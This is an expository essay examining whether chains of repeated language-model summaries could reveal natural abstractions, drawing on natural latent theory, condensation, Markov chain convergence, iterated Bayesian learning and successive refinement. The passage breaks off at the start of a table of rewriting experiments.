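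Soares's other complaint is harder to answer. A variable may make distant parts of a system independent even if there is no small, easily computed summary of what a local observation reveals about that variable. Soares thought that the existence of such summaries was what needed explaining, and that a theorem which assumes them comes close to assuming its conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap. The natural latent theorem makes the assumption explicit, as the redundancy condition, but can't establish how often the world satisfies it. Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitive examples, such as gases and dice, and leave that question to observation.

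Another of their examples can apply to summary chains. Suppose a Markov chain almost certainly conserves one component of its state over many steps and thoroughly scrambles the rest. The conserved component is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last. Similarly, if a summariser always keeps the place name and eventually loses everything else, the place name is a natural latent between the source text and the hundredth summary. An experimenter who used these two texts as $X_1$ and $X_2$ would again be defining an abstraction as whatever the summariser keeps. The variables have to come from either the source text or the world it describes instead.

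### Dividing a text into variables

*Natural Abstractions* has a simple example of how much the choice of variables matters. In a version with numbers, two particles lie on a line, both on the same side of the origin and about three units from it, with an independent normal error of one unit in each position. Either particle reveals which side they are on, so the side is close to a natural latent. The same system can also be described by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. The centre still reveals the side, but the separation depends only on the difference between the two errors and is independent of the centre. Because the new variables share no information, only a constant satisfies both conditions for a natural latent. Both descriptions are valid, and physicists use both.

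Copying and merging variables cause similar trouble. If we add a second copy of a variable, all the information in it becomes redundant, and if we merge two variables into one, information that only those two shared no longer counts as redundant.

Physical location partly solves this problem. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separate places or times, although the mathematics doesn't require it. An observer near one particle sees that particle, but would have to see both to learn their separation. Creatures with local senses therefore have a reason to prefer some variables to others. *Natural Abstractions* grants that practical problems may often have one intuitively right choice, but calls this extremely speculative and says there is no good theory for finding it. One of the review's authors later wrote that they still stood by its criticisms.

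A text has no particles, and there are at least four reasonable ways to divide it. Whether the flood in the story of Brask is a natural latent depends on which one is used.

| Variables | Does each one reveal the flood? | Are they independent given the flood? |
|---|---|---|
| Words | No. "The" and "bread" could appear in almost any story. | No. Grammar links neighbouring words. |
| Sentences | Some do, but "The bakery gave them bread" does not. | No. Two of them also share the loss of the bridge. |
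| Facts | Some do. | It depends on where one fact ends and the next begins. |
| Separate reports of the event | Nearly always. | Roughly, if the reporters worked independently. |

If the variables are sentences, we could relax the redundancy condition. *A summary of condensation*, a post that compares natural latents with a rival theory, uses a weaker version in which any one variable may be missing as long as the others together reveal the latent. The flood passes that test, since the story still implies a flood after we delete any single sentence. But it fails mediation, because the sentences about the mayor and the engineers both concern the bridge.

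Sentences in an article also share information that no reader would call the point of the story. In a collection of articles in several languages, almost any sentence is enough to identify the language of its article. A natural latent must contain all redundant information, so any natural latent over those sentences would include the language. A chain of summaries that stayed in English for a hundred steps would therefore preserve something natural by the definition, but we couldn't learn from this which concepts a model uses for floods.

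A text can be divided into facts in more than one way. "The mayor closed the bridge before it fell" could be one fact or three. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) argues more generally that dividing observations into variables imposes a conceptual frame. If the experimenter uses human concepts to list the facts, those concepts are likely to appear natural in the results.

Separate reports are the best of the four. Each reporter at Brask would mention the flood, and the other details in their reports would be roughly independent unless they copied one another. *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* notes that Wentworth's work mostly concerns latents that make whole samples independent, whereas machine learning researchers usually look for latents that make the features within one sample, such as the pixels of an image, independent. Here, each report is a sample and its words are features.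 A chain that starts from one report works within a single sample, so it isn't obvious that it would keep what many reports have in common.

Collecting the reports is also somewhat circular, because someone has to decide that ten articles describe the same event before looking for what they share. Soares raised a similar worry that defining a window by what one could infer from other windows requires knowing which things are windows. This may not rule out the method, because a date and a place name would be enough to collect the articles, and neither depends on the concept of a flood.

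An abstraction can also be defined without variables, as whatever stays recognisable under a chosen set of changes. *Abstraction As Symmetry* gives the example of a flower, which is still recognisable after it moves, wilts or has all its molecules replaced. For a text, the changes might be translation, reordering or a different narrator. This fits the way people talk about the gist of a story, but someone still has to choose the changes instead of the variables. For example, the abstraction would keep Brask only if the chosen changes didn't include a change of setting.

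### Whose probabilities?

Natural latents also depend on a probability distribution. Suppose Carol already knows that the coin's bias is 0.6. To her the two batches are independent, so a latent variable has nothing to explain and the coin has only a trivial natural latent, even though it has a nearly natural one for Alice. Demski makes the same point about the theory he reviews, in which a coin's bias can be a latent variable only if it is unknown.

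For texts, this means that the analysis leaves out what every reader already knows. The story of Brask makes no sense to someone who doesn't know that people avoid sleeping in flooded houses. But a competent reader doesn't learn this from any sentence, so it can't be part of what the sentences share. The natural latents of any particular text might therefore omit the concepts a model relies on most.

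The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 that all latent variables, including the ones psychologists use to explain test scores, "will never be anything beyond what has been specified in the model" (quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). He added that they contain nothing more than the observed variables do.

An exact natural latent supports that second remark, since anyone can calculate the latent from either observed part. But the theorem weakens Everitt's main point. If every model that makes the same predictions and explains the same dependence must contain a certain variable, that variable is more than a convenience for one modeller. It depends on what the models predict and how people have divided the observations, but not on which of the models we use.

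This helps because we can use observations to show that a prediction is wrong, but not to choose between two latent structures that make the same predictions. Learners who see enough of the same data therefore have a reason to move towards the same predictions. Small disagreements also need not cause large errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one distribution satisfies a condition such as mediation exactly, and a second distribution over the same variables is within $\epsilon$ bits of it, the second satisfies the condition with an error of at most $\epsilon$.

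It is less clear that the assumption holds for texts. A person and a language model don't assign the same probability to every way a news story might continue, and nobody has measured how much of the theorem would still hold given that difference. Two language models may agree more closely, but if they trained on the same writing, that alone could explain the agreement.

Philosophers have long debated natural kinds, which are categories that correspond to real structure in the world rather than human convention. *Natural Abstractions* compares the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions to the position that natural kinds exist. It also notes that philosophers dispute whether artefacts such as cars can be natural kinds, whereas Wentworth's theory easily includes them, because cars have plenty in common whoever made them.

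Natural latents don't settle the debate, since a sceptic can say that choosing the variables already involves convention. Some conventions can also count as natural under the definition. A mayor exists only because people agree to have one, but once a town has a mayor, its budgets, signatures and newspaper reports all carry information about who that is. Over documents from Brask, "the mayor is Ida Venn" could be as good a natural latent as the temperature of a gas. A summary chain that kept the mayor would then have kept something natural by this definition, but that would be weak evidence about what a mind without human institutions would learn.

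### A function that nobody can compute

The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but that function may be too hard to compute. Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of primes, the smaller one first, and Bob's is their product. Bob's number determines Alice's pair, because a product of two primes has only one prime factorisation. But if the primes are large enough, no known method can recover them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. *Natural Abstractions* used one-way permutations to raise the same problem for all the theory's results as of 2023.

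When people hope that an AI shares their concepts, they mean that translation would be fairly easy. The review points out that this hope can't be stated in information theory. A version that accounts for limits on computation exists, and according to the review, it is possible that most results would carry over, but also very plausible that they would need important changes. A later comment on the review adds that the theory should engage with research on learning, because a concept might satisfy every condition and still take too many examples or too much computation to learn.

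One argument for the theory is that minds have to use their concepts as well as store them. A model would get no benefit from information about floods stored in a form it could not use. This makes a deliberately scrambled format unlikely, but two systems could still have efficient formats that are hard to translate into each other.

The problem is easy to overlook in a summary chain, because the summary appears only after the model has translated its internal state into ordinary English by an unknown process.

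### Summaries for a purpose

A perfect description of a system doesn't depend on what anyone wants to do with it, but a summary has to leave things out, and somebody's interests can affect what is left out. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but sometimes it didn't exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Both groups could think about the same sea, but each used concepts that suited its own tools.

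Land ownership law is another case. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the space above the land to an indefinite height. This concept worked well enough until people wanted to fly aeroplanes. It would have let landowners forbid flights, so the law changed.

Wentworth accepts that values affect which concepts a mind uses. A being with no interest in the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he thinks the set of available concepts is fixed, whatever a mind values. He replies to the aeroplane case that the concept stayed the same and the law had defined it poorly. People are bad at defining their concepts formally, so they revise the definitions when they find a mistake in a new situation.

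The reply is plausible for trees, but for land ownership it is too convenient, because any change in the concept could be redescribed as a correction to its definition. Testing the claim would require a way to identify the underlying concept without relying on what people say about it. The theory is meant to provide one but does not yet do so.

A natural latent contains all the information that the parts share, and its definition makes no reference to anyone's goals. But if the word limit is too tight to hold all of that information, the summariser has to drop some, and neither condition determines which. That choice depends on the summary's purpose. An insurer reading about Brask would keep the bridge, and a relief agency would keep the forty families. An instruction that only says to summarise leaves the purpose unstated, so the model has to supply one. As the limit tightens at each step,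 the result depends more and more on that purpose.

### Separating one concept from another

The theory of natural latents defines everything that the parts of a system share, but it has no way to divide that shared information into separate concepts. For example, if a gear's speed and temperature together form a natural latent, so do their sum and difference, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either pair.

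Wentworth relies here on the claim that concepts have gaps between them. He compares this to clustering points, where one algorithm might find six clusters, another three and another two, but we wouldn't expect a continuous range of answers. His best evidence is that people learn words from very few examples. If there were a continuum of concepts near "snow", a child who had seen snow twice couldn't tell which one an adult meant.

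This is good evidence that people's concepts are few compared with all the possible ones. But children and adults have very similar brains, so it doesn't show that other kinds of mind have the same gaps. Soares guessed that any notion of natural abstraction loose enough to include windows would include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it noticed.

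Summary chains can't easily show whether there are gaps between concepts, because language has gaps either way. A chain may jump from "flood" to "disaster" to "event" only because English has no words for the points in between. If it stays at "flood" for fifty steps, the same lack of words might be the reason.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is the most developed attempt to divide shared information into pieces. Demski explains it using the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

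Such a desk in Brask might take questions about the roads and the schools. Each answer takes two bits. The two answers share one bit, whether the river has flooded, and the other bits are independent.

| Notebooks | Roads only | Schools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook containing everything | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One complete notebook per question | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
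| A shared flood notebook, plus one for roads and one for schools | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

No arrangement can beat the last row, because the clerks must always carry at least as much information as the answers contain. The first and last rows both store three bits, so we couldn't choose between them by total length alone. *Condensation and relevance* describes compression as mashing information together, whereas condensation also sorts it into discrete parts. Here the sorting produces a separate notebook for the flood.

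Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it reaches the minimum for every set of questions. *A summary of condensation* explains that this requires the answer to any one question to reveal the full contents of every notebook with that question's label, so each shared notebook must satisfy the redundancy condition for the questions on its label. If two people have perfect arrangements, each notebook in one is a function of the notebooks in the other that have at least the same labels. The agreement theorem for natural latents is the special case with one shared notebook.

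The same post tries the idea on 36 points that form four clusters in two larger groups. A model that generates the points one by one, each depending on all the earlier ones, does perfectly on the whole set and badly on most smaller sets. A model with separate variables for the groups, the clusters and their shape comes close to the minimum on most sets. It falls short because a single point gives only an estimate of its cluster's centre.

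Condensation also makes the role of purpose explicit. Demski suggests reading the given variables as questions that interest somebody, and different questions can produce different notebooks. In the best case, it doesn't matter how often people ask each question, which removes one arbitrary choice, but somebody still has to supply the list of questions.

The theory covers fewer cases than its statement of perfect agreement suggests. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step. Two people might summarise it by recording its height at different moments. Their records would not match one for one, but a few records from one set are enough to estimate any record in the other well. Eisenstat also doubts that the colours at different points of a visual scene would satisfy his strong conditions, because a tree and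 its branches, for example, are too close in scale for their variables to separate cleanly.

A news story probably resembles the scene more than the coin. "The flood", "the damage" and "the loss of the bridge" overlap, and one model might organise the event around two of them while another uses the third. The two models could then have the same information about Brask but no concept in common, and an experimenter who compared only the last word left in each chain would wrongly conclude that their information differed.

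## What a repeated summariser must converge to

A long enough summary chain will show some kind of convergence with almost any summariser, even a program with no concepts. This follows from simple mathematics, so an experimenter needs to know what kind of convergence is guaranteed before treating a stable summary as evidence about a model. The guarantee depends mainly on how the model picks its words.

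### Always picking the likeliest word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If an experimenter makes it always output the most probable token, the same input always gives the same output. If the experimenter also caps summaries at 30 words, only finitely many are possible, so the chain must eventually repeat a text. Each summary depends only on the previous text, so the chain then repeats everything that followed the first occurrence. If the repeated text comes back after one step, it is a fixed point, and otherwise the chain has entered a cycle.

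This argument doesn't depend on the content of the texts, and it gives no useful limit on how long a chain can run before it repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{141}$ texts of 30 words. If a rule assigned each text a random successor, a chain would run for more than $10^{70}$ steps on average before its first repeat. Real chains often settle within a few steps, and the finite number of texts can't explain why they settle so quickly.

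The more likely reason is that summarisers mostly shorten long texts and leave short ones alone. A summariser that always returned either a shorter text or the same one could never cycle between several texts, because it would have to lengthen a text to get back to an earlier one. It could also change the 56-word story of Brask at most 56 times, because each change would remove at least one word. Quick settling is therefore a fairly uninteresting property of the summariser.

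A deterministic chain loses information only when two different texts have the same summary, after which their chains are identical. Chains from different sources can end at any number of different fixed points. A program that returns its input unchanged gives every source its own fixed point, while one that always returns "Something happened" gives them all the same one. Each chain looks equally stable in both cases, but with a thousand equally likely sources, the final text carries about ten bits of information about the source in the first case and none in the second.

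### Sampling and the loss of the source

More often, the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If it can pick any token, then every text under the cap has some chance of being the next summary, whatever the current text is. Let $N$ be the number of permitted texts and $\delta$ the smallest probability of moving from any text to any text, itself included. Each step is then equivalent to ignoring the input and picking one of the $N$ texts with equal probability, with probability $N\delta$, and otherwise picking according to the remaining probabilities.

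Once the summariser has ignored its input, the chain contains no information about the source. The probability that this hasn't happened after $n$ steps is $(1 - N\delta)^n$, which gives

$$I(T_0; T_n) \leq (1 - N\delta)^n \, H(T_0)$$

The right side tends to zero, so the chain eventually loses all information about the source. The probabilities of the different texts also approach the same stationary distribution from every starting point, meaning a distribution that another step leaves unchanged. Chains that start from a story about a flood and a story about an election would eventually produce the same texts with nearly the same probabilities.

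*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves a related result about a different chain, in which each step adds one token to the text in the model's context window. That chain also has a unique stationary distribution, and models with larger context windows need more steps to reach it. The paper interprets this distribution as a proxy for the model's understanding of language. A summary chain has its own stationary distribution, because each step produces a whole text in response to an instruction.

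The loss may take longer than any experiment. If $N\delta$ is $10^{-50}$, this bound stays near $H(T_0)$ for about $10^{50}$ steps. In practice the loss could be much faster, since most changes to a text come from small rewordings and not from the summariser ignoring it altogether, but we can't tell from the theorem how much faster.

Most systems also exclude improbable tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 90 per cent. Suppose the current text is "Flood destroys a bridge" and the model gives a probability of 0.97 to each of the five tokens needed to reproduce it (four words and a stop token). Unrestricted sampling copies the text about 86 per cent of the time, so the text is more likely than not to change within five steps. With a 90 per cent cut-off, only the top token is allowed each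 time, so the text never changes. The model has the same probabilities in both cases, and hence presumably the same concepts, but the chain has a fixed point only with the cut-off.

These forbidden moves can split the texts into several groups that a chain can enter but not leave. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, call such groups "sinks". The source can affect which sink a chain ends in, so some information about the source can last forever, though the amount may be tiny. For example, if half the sources lead to the first of two sinks 60 per cent of the time and the other half lead there 40 per cent of the time, the final sink provides about 0.03 bits of information on which half the source came from.

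Geng and colleagues make the same point about repeated rewriting, and warn that nothing guarantees a single end state. They can guarantee only that if two chains start from different distributions over texts, another step can't increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those distributions. The distributions may stop approaching each other while still far apart. The texts also don't have to become less varied. A chain that starts from one known text has no variety, so sampling can only add some at first.

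A similar result holds for signals that pass through a line of noisy channels connected by relays. According to *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016), if each relay can process only blocks of a fixed size, the capacity of the line falls exponentially fast as the line gets longer, towards the zero-error capacity, which is the highest rate at which messages can be sent with no chance of confusion. In one step of a summary chain, two texts can be confused if they share any possible summary. Under unrestricted sampling, every pair of texts shares one, whereas truncated sampling may leave many pairs that don't.

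### A plateau before the loss

A chain that must lose everything can still be informative for a long time. Suppose it has only two states, say a text about the flood and a text about the mayor, and it switches between them with probability 0.001 at each step. After $n$ steps, the probability that it is in the state where it started is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.998^n\right)$$

If both starting states are equally likely, the chain starts with one bit of information about its origin.

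| Steps | Probability of being in the starting state | Bits left about the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.684 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.509 | 0.0002 |

In the limit, the chain spends half its time in each state regardless of where it started, so the limit doesn't depend on the source. But after ten steps, someone could still infer the starting state correctly 99 per cent of the time. If dozens of other details from the source had been lost in the first two steps, the summaries would seem to have stabilised over the next ten, with one bit of information about the source remaining.

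This makes the middle of a chain more useful than its end. A text that stays the same for ten steps might be the same for every source, in which case it carries no information about any of them. To find how much information about the source survives at a plateau, an experimenter has to run chains from many sources and check whether the texts at step ten can still be matched to their sources.

The switching rate is a property of the summariser, though, and we can't assume it reflects a gap between two concepts. We can infer only that the summariser in this chain rarely turns one text into the other.

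### Learners who converge to their prior

If the long-run distribution doesn't depend on the source, it must depend on the summariser. Griffiths and Kalish worked out this distribution for a chain of ideal learners. They were studying iterated learning, or how languages change when each generation learns from the one before.

In their model, the first learner sees some data, such as a few utterances, and picks a hypothesis about the language that produced them. The learner then uses this hypothesis to produce new utterances, which are the only data the second learner gets, and so on. All learners have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they give to the hypotheses before seeing any data. They use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the data, then pick a hypothesis at random according to the resulting posterior probabilities. A learner who considers a hypothesis 70 per cent likely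 after seeing the data picks it 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Each learner passes on one datum, which points to the learner's own hypothesis 90 per cent of the time and to the other one 10 per cent of the time. A learner who sees a datum for A gives A a posterior probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2} = 0.973$$

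and one who sees a datum for B gives A a probability of 0.308. If the previous learner held A, the next one therefore holds A with probability $0.9 \times 0.973 + 0.1 \times 0.308 = 0.906$. If the previous learner held B, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.973 + 0.9 \times 0.308 = 0.374$.

| Learners after the first | Probability of A if the first held A | Probability of A if the first held B |
|---|---|---|
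| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

Both columns approach 0.8, the prior probability of A. Informally, this is because the prior influences every step, while the first learner's evidence enters the chain only once. More precisely, suppose a learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data it produces then follow the distribution that the next learner expects. Averaged over such data, the next learner's posterior equals the prior, so the next learner also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain. If a chain has only one stationary distribution and doesn't alternate forever, it converges to that distribution.

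Unless the data are perfect, making them more reliable delays this result but does not change it. With data that are 99 per cent reliable, the distance from the prior takes about eleven learners to halve, instead of slightly more than one. With perfect data the distance never shrinks, because each learner recovers the previous hypothesis exactly, so both hypotheses are sinks. A chain with almost perfect data therefore has a long plateau, like the chain that switches once in a thousand steps.

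Griffiths and Kalish point out that iterated learning is a form of Gibbs sampling, the procedure behind Wentworth's definition of redundant information. The learners alternately redraw a hypothesis from the data and data from the hypothesis. Wentworth looks for information about the start that survives this process, while Griffiths and Kalish study what replaces the information that is lost. If learners can always identify a hypothesis exactly from the data, it is redundant in Wentworth's sense and survives. If the data leave any doubt between two hypotheses, their relative probabilities eventually match the prior. In a summary chain, the source could fix some of the content while the model's expectations fill in the rest.

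The utterances also have a long-run distribution, the one we would get by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and then producing data from it. In a summary chain we see only the texts, so we would expect late summaries to resemble what the model would write if it had to invent a summary with no source. Kalish (2007) reports that human learners in a similar experiment converged to their own biases.

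All this assumes that the chain receives nothing from the world after the first step. Suppose that B is true and that each learner sees one fresh datum from the world, also 90 per cent reliable, as well as the previous learner's datum. The same calculation then gives a long-run probability of 0.43 for A, down from 0.8, so the result depends on the truth as well as the prior. In an ordinary summary chain, no step after the first goes back to the source, so nothing corrects the drift in this way.

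### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if learners always pick the most probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random. With priors of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, a datum for B raises B's probability to 0.692. Each learner therefore adopts whichever hypothesis the datum supports, and the chain switches in either direction one time in ten. In the long run it spends half its time on each hypothesis, even though every learner initially considered A four times as likely as B.

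If we raise the prior for A to 0.95, a datum for B no longer outweighs it. Every learner after the first picks A, so the long-run share of A is 100 per cent. This share no longer measures the prior, because any prior between 0.5 and 0.9 gives 50 per cent and any prior above 0.9 gives 100 per cent.

Small preferences can also have large effects. Suppose half of the data are equally likely under both hypotheses. A learner who always picks the more probable hypothesis will choose A after seeing such a datum, even if the prior for A is only 0.51. The long-run share of A is then about 92 per cent, whether the prior is 0.51 or 0.89. Learners who sample from the posterior would end at 51 and 89 per cent, matching their priors.

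The amount of data also matters when learners pick the most likely language. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners choosing among 260 toy languages. Four were compositional, meaning that parts of each word corresponded to parts of its meaning, and the other 256 could pair words and meanings arbitrarily. In one version, the four shared half of the prior probability, so each was 64 times as likely beforehand as each of the others. When learners picked the most likely language after only one or two utterances, with a 5 per cent error rate, the chain produced only compositional languages. With three utterances the other languages began to appear, and with ten they appeared more often. For learners who sampled, the number of utterances did not affect each language's long-run share, only how long the chain took to settle.

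This matters when choosing settings for a summary chain. A model that always picks the most likely token is more like a learner who picks the most likely hypothesis, though picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely text. If such a chain ends at "Flood destroys a bridge", the model may have a strong tendency to write about bridges, or a very slight one that each step has reinforced. A tighter word limit may also give the model's tendencies more influence over the final summary, as fewer utterances did in the simulation.

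### Is a summariser like a Bayesian learner?

Some of the assumptions fit repeated summarisation well. Griffiths and Kalish require every learner to be the same, and a chain that uses one model with one instruction meets this condition. A chain with a shrinking word limit doesn't, because the instruction changes at every step. The learner's behaviour also only has to approximate the result of calculating with a list of hypotheses. The learner doesn't have to store the list or do the calculation.

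The main difference is that a summariser tries to preserve a text in fewer words, which it can do by copying, while a learner in the model guesses what process produced the text and then produces a new example. A learner that has seen "The river flooded the town" might infer a language and produce a different sentence in it. A summariser may return the same sentence. If it always does so, the sentence is a sink, and thousands of other short sentences may be sinks as well. In that case the chain never reaches a common long-run distribution, so the proof doesn't apply.

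The proof also assumes that each learner interprets data using the same probabilities the previous learner used to produce them. There is no obvious reason to expect a language model to do this with its own summaries. It may read "Forty families left their homes" as if a journalist had written it, without allowing for a summariser being more likely than a journalist to leave out the bakery. Each step could then misread the previous summary in the same direction, and the chain could drift somewhere other than the prior.

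Griffiths and Kalish describe the prior as everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including memory limits and data from other domains. Even where the analogy holds, a summariser's prior would include its habits of style and its training on news reports, so it isn't a list of the model's concepts. The instruction matters too, because a model asked for a headline has different tendencies from the same model asked for an abstract.

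A weaker conclusion holds even if the learners aren't Bayesian. If a chain forgets its source, its long-run distribution depends only on the summariser. Griffiths and Kalish see iterated learning as a way to study the minds of the learners, and running a chain to its limit might likewise be a way to study a model's tendencies. But the proposed test was supposed to show what the model treats as important in a particular text about the world, and the limit of such a chain doesn't depend on that text.

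### When compressing in stages costs nothing

The shrinking version of the chain needs a different analysis because nobody runs it to a limit. Its four-word summary comes from an eight-word summary, which comes from a fifteen-word one. We can compare that four-word summary with one written directly from the source. The theory of successive refinement explains when the two should be equally good.

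Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, start with the opposite procedure. A sender describes something in a few bits and later adds more bits to make the description more accurate. They ask when both the short description and the extended one can be the best possible for their lengths, where "best" means having the smallest average error by some fixed measure. They prove that this is possible exactly when the best descriptions can form a Markov chain:

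$$\text{source} \to \text{fine description} \to \text{coarse description}$$

In other words, it must be possible to produce the best coarse description from the best fine one without looking at the source again. A chain of ever-shorter summaries has to do the same, so this condition also determines whether compressing in stages gives a worse result than compressing directly.

It can fail even for a single number. Suppose the number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we judge descriptions by their average squared error. The best one-bit description gives the number's sign. The best two-bit description divides the line at about −0.98, 0 and 0.98, so it refines the first. But the best three-bit description divides it at about 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. If we know only that the number lies between 0.50 and 1.05, we can't tell which side of 0.98 it is on.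 We therefore can't work out the best two-bit description from the best three-bit one, even though the three-bit one contains more information.

The problem disappears if the sender describes a long block of such numbers together. Equitz and Cover show that describing the block in stages then needs no extra bits per number in the limit. The same is true for any source with finitely many symbols when the error is the proportion of symbols that are wrong. But long blocks don't always help. In their counterexample, the source produces 1, 2 or 3, with 2 fairly rare, and the error is the distance between the guess and the truth. At one level of detail, the best description uses only 1 and 3. At a certain coarser level, it also uses 2, presumably as a safe guess in the middle. The receiver can't produce the right mixture of all three values from the finer description, which has only two.

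Summaries have a similar problem because each fact must be included whole or left out. Suppose a reader of the Brask story gives a summary 9 points for saying what happened to the bridge, 7 for the families and 6 for the rebuilding time. Stating these facts takes ten, eight and seven words respectively. The best fifteen-word summary leaves out the bridge and includes the other two facts, for 13 points. The best ten-word summary contains only the bridge, for 9 points. Someone who cuts the fifteen-word summary to ten words can score at most 7, by keeping the families, because the most valuable fact is already gone.

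The lumps matter less when there are many small facts and plenty of room, much as the cuts stop mattering for long blocks of numbers. A summary of a novel that goes from 2,000 words to 1,000 may lose little by working in stages. We should expect the worst mismatch in the last few steps of a shrinking chain, from fifteen words to eight and then four, which also produce the striking final words.

Summarising in stages works less well if the purpose changes between stages. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) considers a source with two independent parts and two summaries, one for predicting each part. The shortest summary that serves the first purpose contains nothing about the second part, so the second summary can't be written from it. A chain of ever-shorter summaries has the same problem if the model assumes one purpose when it summarises a page and another when it shortens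 a sentence.

### Stepwise and direct summaries

By any fixed standard, the best direct summary is at least as good as a stepwise one of the same length. Summarising the source in fifteen words and then cutting that to eight is one way of turning the source into eight words, so a direct summariser could have produced the same result. The two are equally good exactly when the best short summary can be written from the best longer one.

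Unlike an ideal summariser, a real model may pick out the main event more reliably from a fifteen-word text than from a whole novel, so its stepwise summary could be better than its direct one. Comparing the two still shows whether summarising in steps changes the result. If stepwise and direct summaries contain the same facts at every length, the model may have a single ranking of those facts and drop the lowest-ranked first. If they differ, either the best short summary includes facts that the best longer one omits, or repeated rewriting has introduced changes. Sampling will also make two direct summaries of the same source differ, so the gap between stepwise and direct summaries has to be larger than that to count as an effect of the steps.

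Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss from repeated compression in a related setting. Language models played small text games with hidden rules. In the basic chain, eight agents each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and its own game. In a second version, agents could also read the complete record of all earlier games when writing their notes, with the same length limit. The difference between the two versions shows how much is lost by writing from a summary instead of the record.

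Liu ran this comparison on the ten games where each model lost most by relying on notes. Agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 points out of 5 in the basic chain and 3.47 when the writer could read the record. A single agent that played all eight games and remembered everything scored 4.24. So writing from the record recovered 70 per cent of the loss for Sol, 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and only 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The length limit wasn't the main problem, because a designer had stated the rules of every game within the same 300 characters.

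The 70 and 82 per cent figures are probably too high for games in general. Choosing the games with the largest losses favours those in which the basic chain was unlucky, and almost any change would look helpful there. Across all 56 games, access to the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, while the agent that remembered everything scored 4.41. Access to the record therefore recovered about 61 per cent of the loss, which was much smaller than in the selected games.

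Liu's chain also does more than summarise, because each agent adds evidence from a new game. Some rules take several games to work out, and early writers leave out observations whose importance isn't clear yet. A news story has no such delay, so repeated summarising might lose less information there. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule stated correctly in one note was also correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. What a late note contained therefore depended heavily on what earlier writers had happened to work out.

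### Which kinds of convergence are evidence?

A result that every summariser must produce can't help us choose between explanations of how one summariser works. Even a result that isn't guaranteed may be poor evidence if a trivial program would also produce it. Two useful comparisons are a program that keeps the first few words of any text, up to the limit, and one that always returns "Something happened".

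| Result | Does mathematics guarantee it? | Trivial program that also produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The chain eventually repeats itself | Yes, if it is deterministic and has a length cap | Both |
| Information about the source levels off | Yes, if every step sees only the last text | Both |
| All sources end in the same long-run distribution | Yes, if every permitted text always has some probability | "Something happened" |
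| The chain settles within a few steps | No | Both |
| Different sources remain distinguishable for many steps | No | First few words |
| Stepwise and direct summaries agree | No | Both |

When their conditions hold, the first three results are not evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The other three are findings about a summariser, but the program that keeps the first few words does perfectly on all of them. Its stepwise and direct summaries always match, because the first eight words of the first fifteen are also the first eight words of the source. News reports put the main event first, so the program would often appear to have found the point of the story. An experimenter could test for this by moving the flood to the last sentence, since a summariser that responds to the event should still include it.

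## Experiments on whether repeated rewriting settles

Mathematics doesn't guarantee that a summary chain will settle within a few steps, or that different sources will stay distinguishable as it settles. Only experiments can show whether real models behave in these ways. In five published experiments, language models process their own or each other's text many times, but none has a model summarise its own summaries, so the results are evidence about related tasks.

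Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, told models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* describes repeated paraphrasing. Geng and colleagues had models rephrase single sentences, and also translate them into another language and back. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of studies that use language models to simulate groups of people, repeats an earlier experiment in which each model relays a message to the next in its own words. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three models talk to each other with a memory of what they had said but no set topic.

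"Temperature" in the table below is the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The model always picks the most probable word at temperature zero, or under "greedy" decoding.

| Experiment | Task | Main models | Sources and steps | Temperature | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
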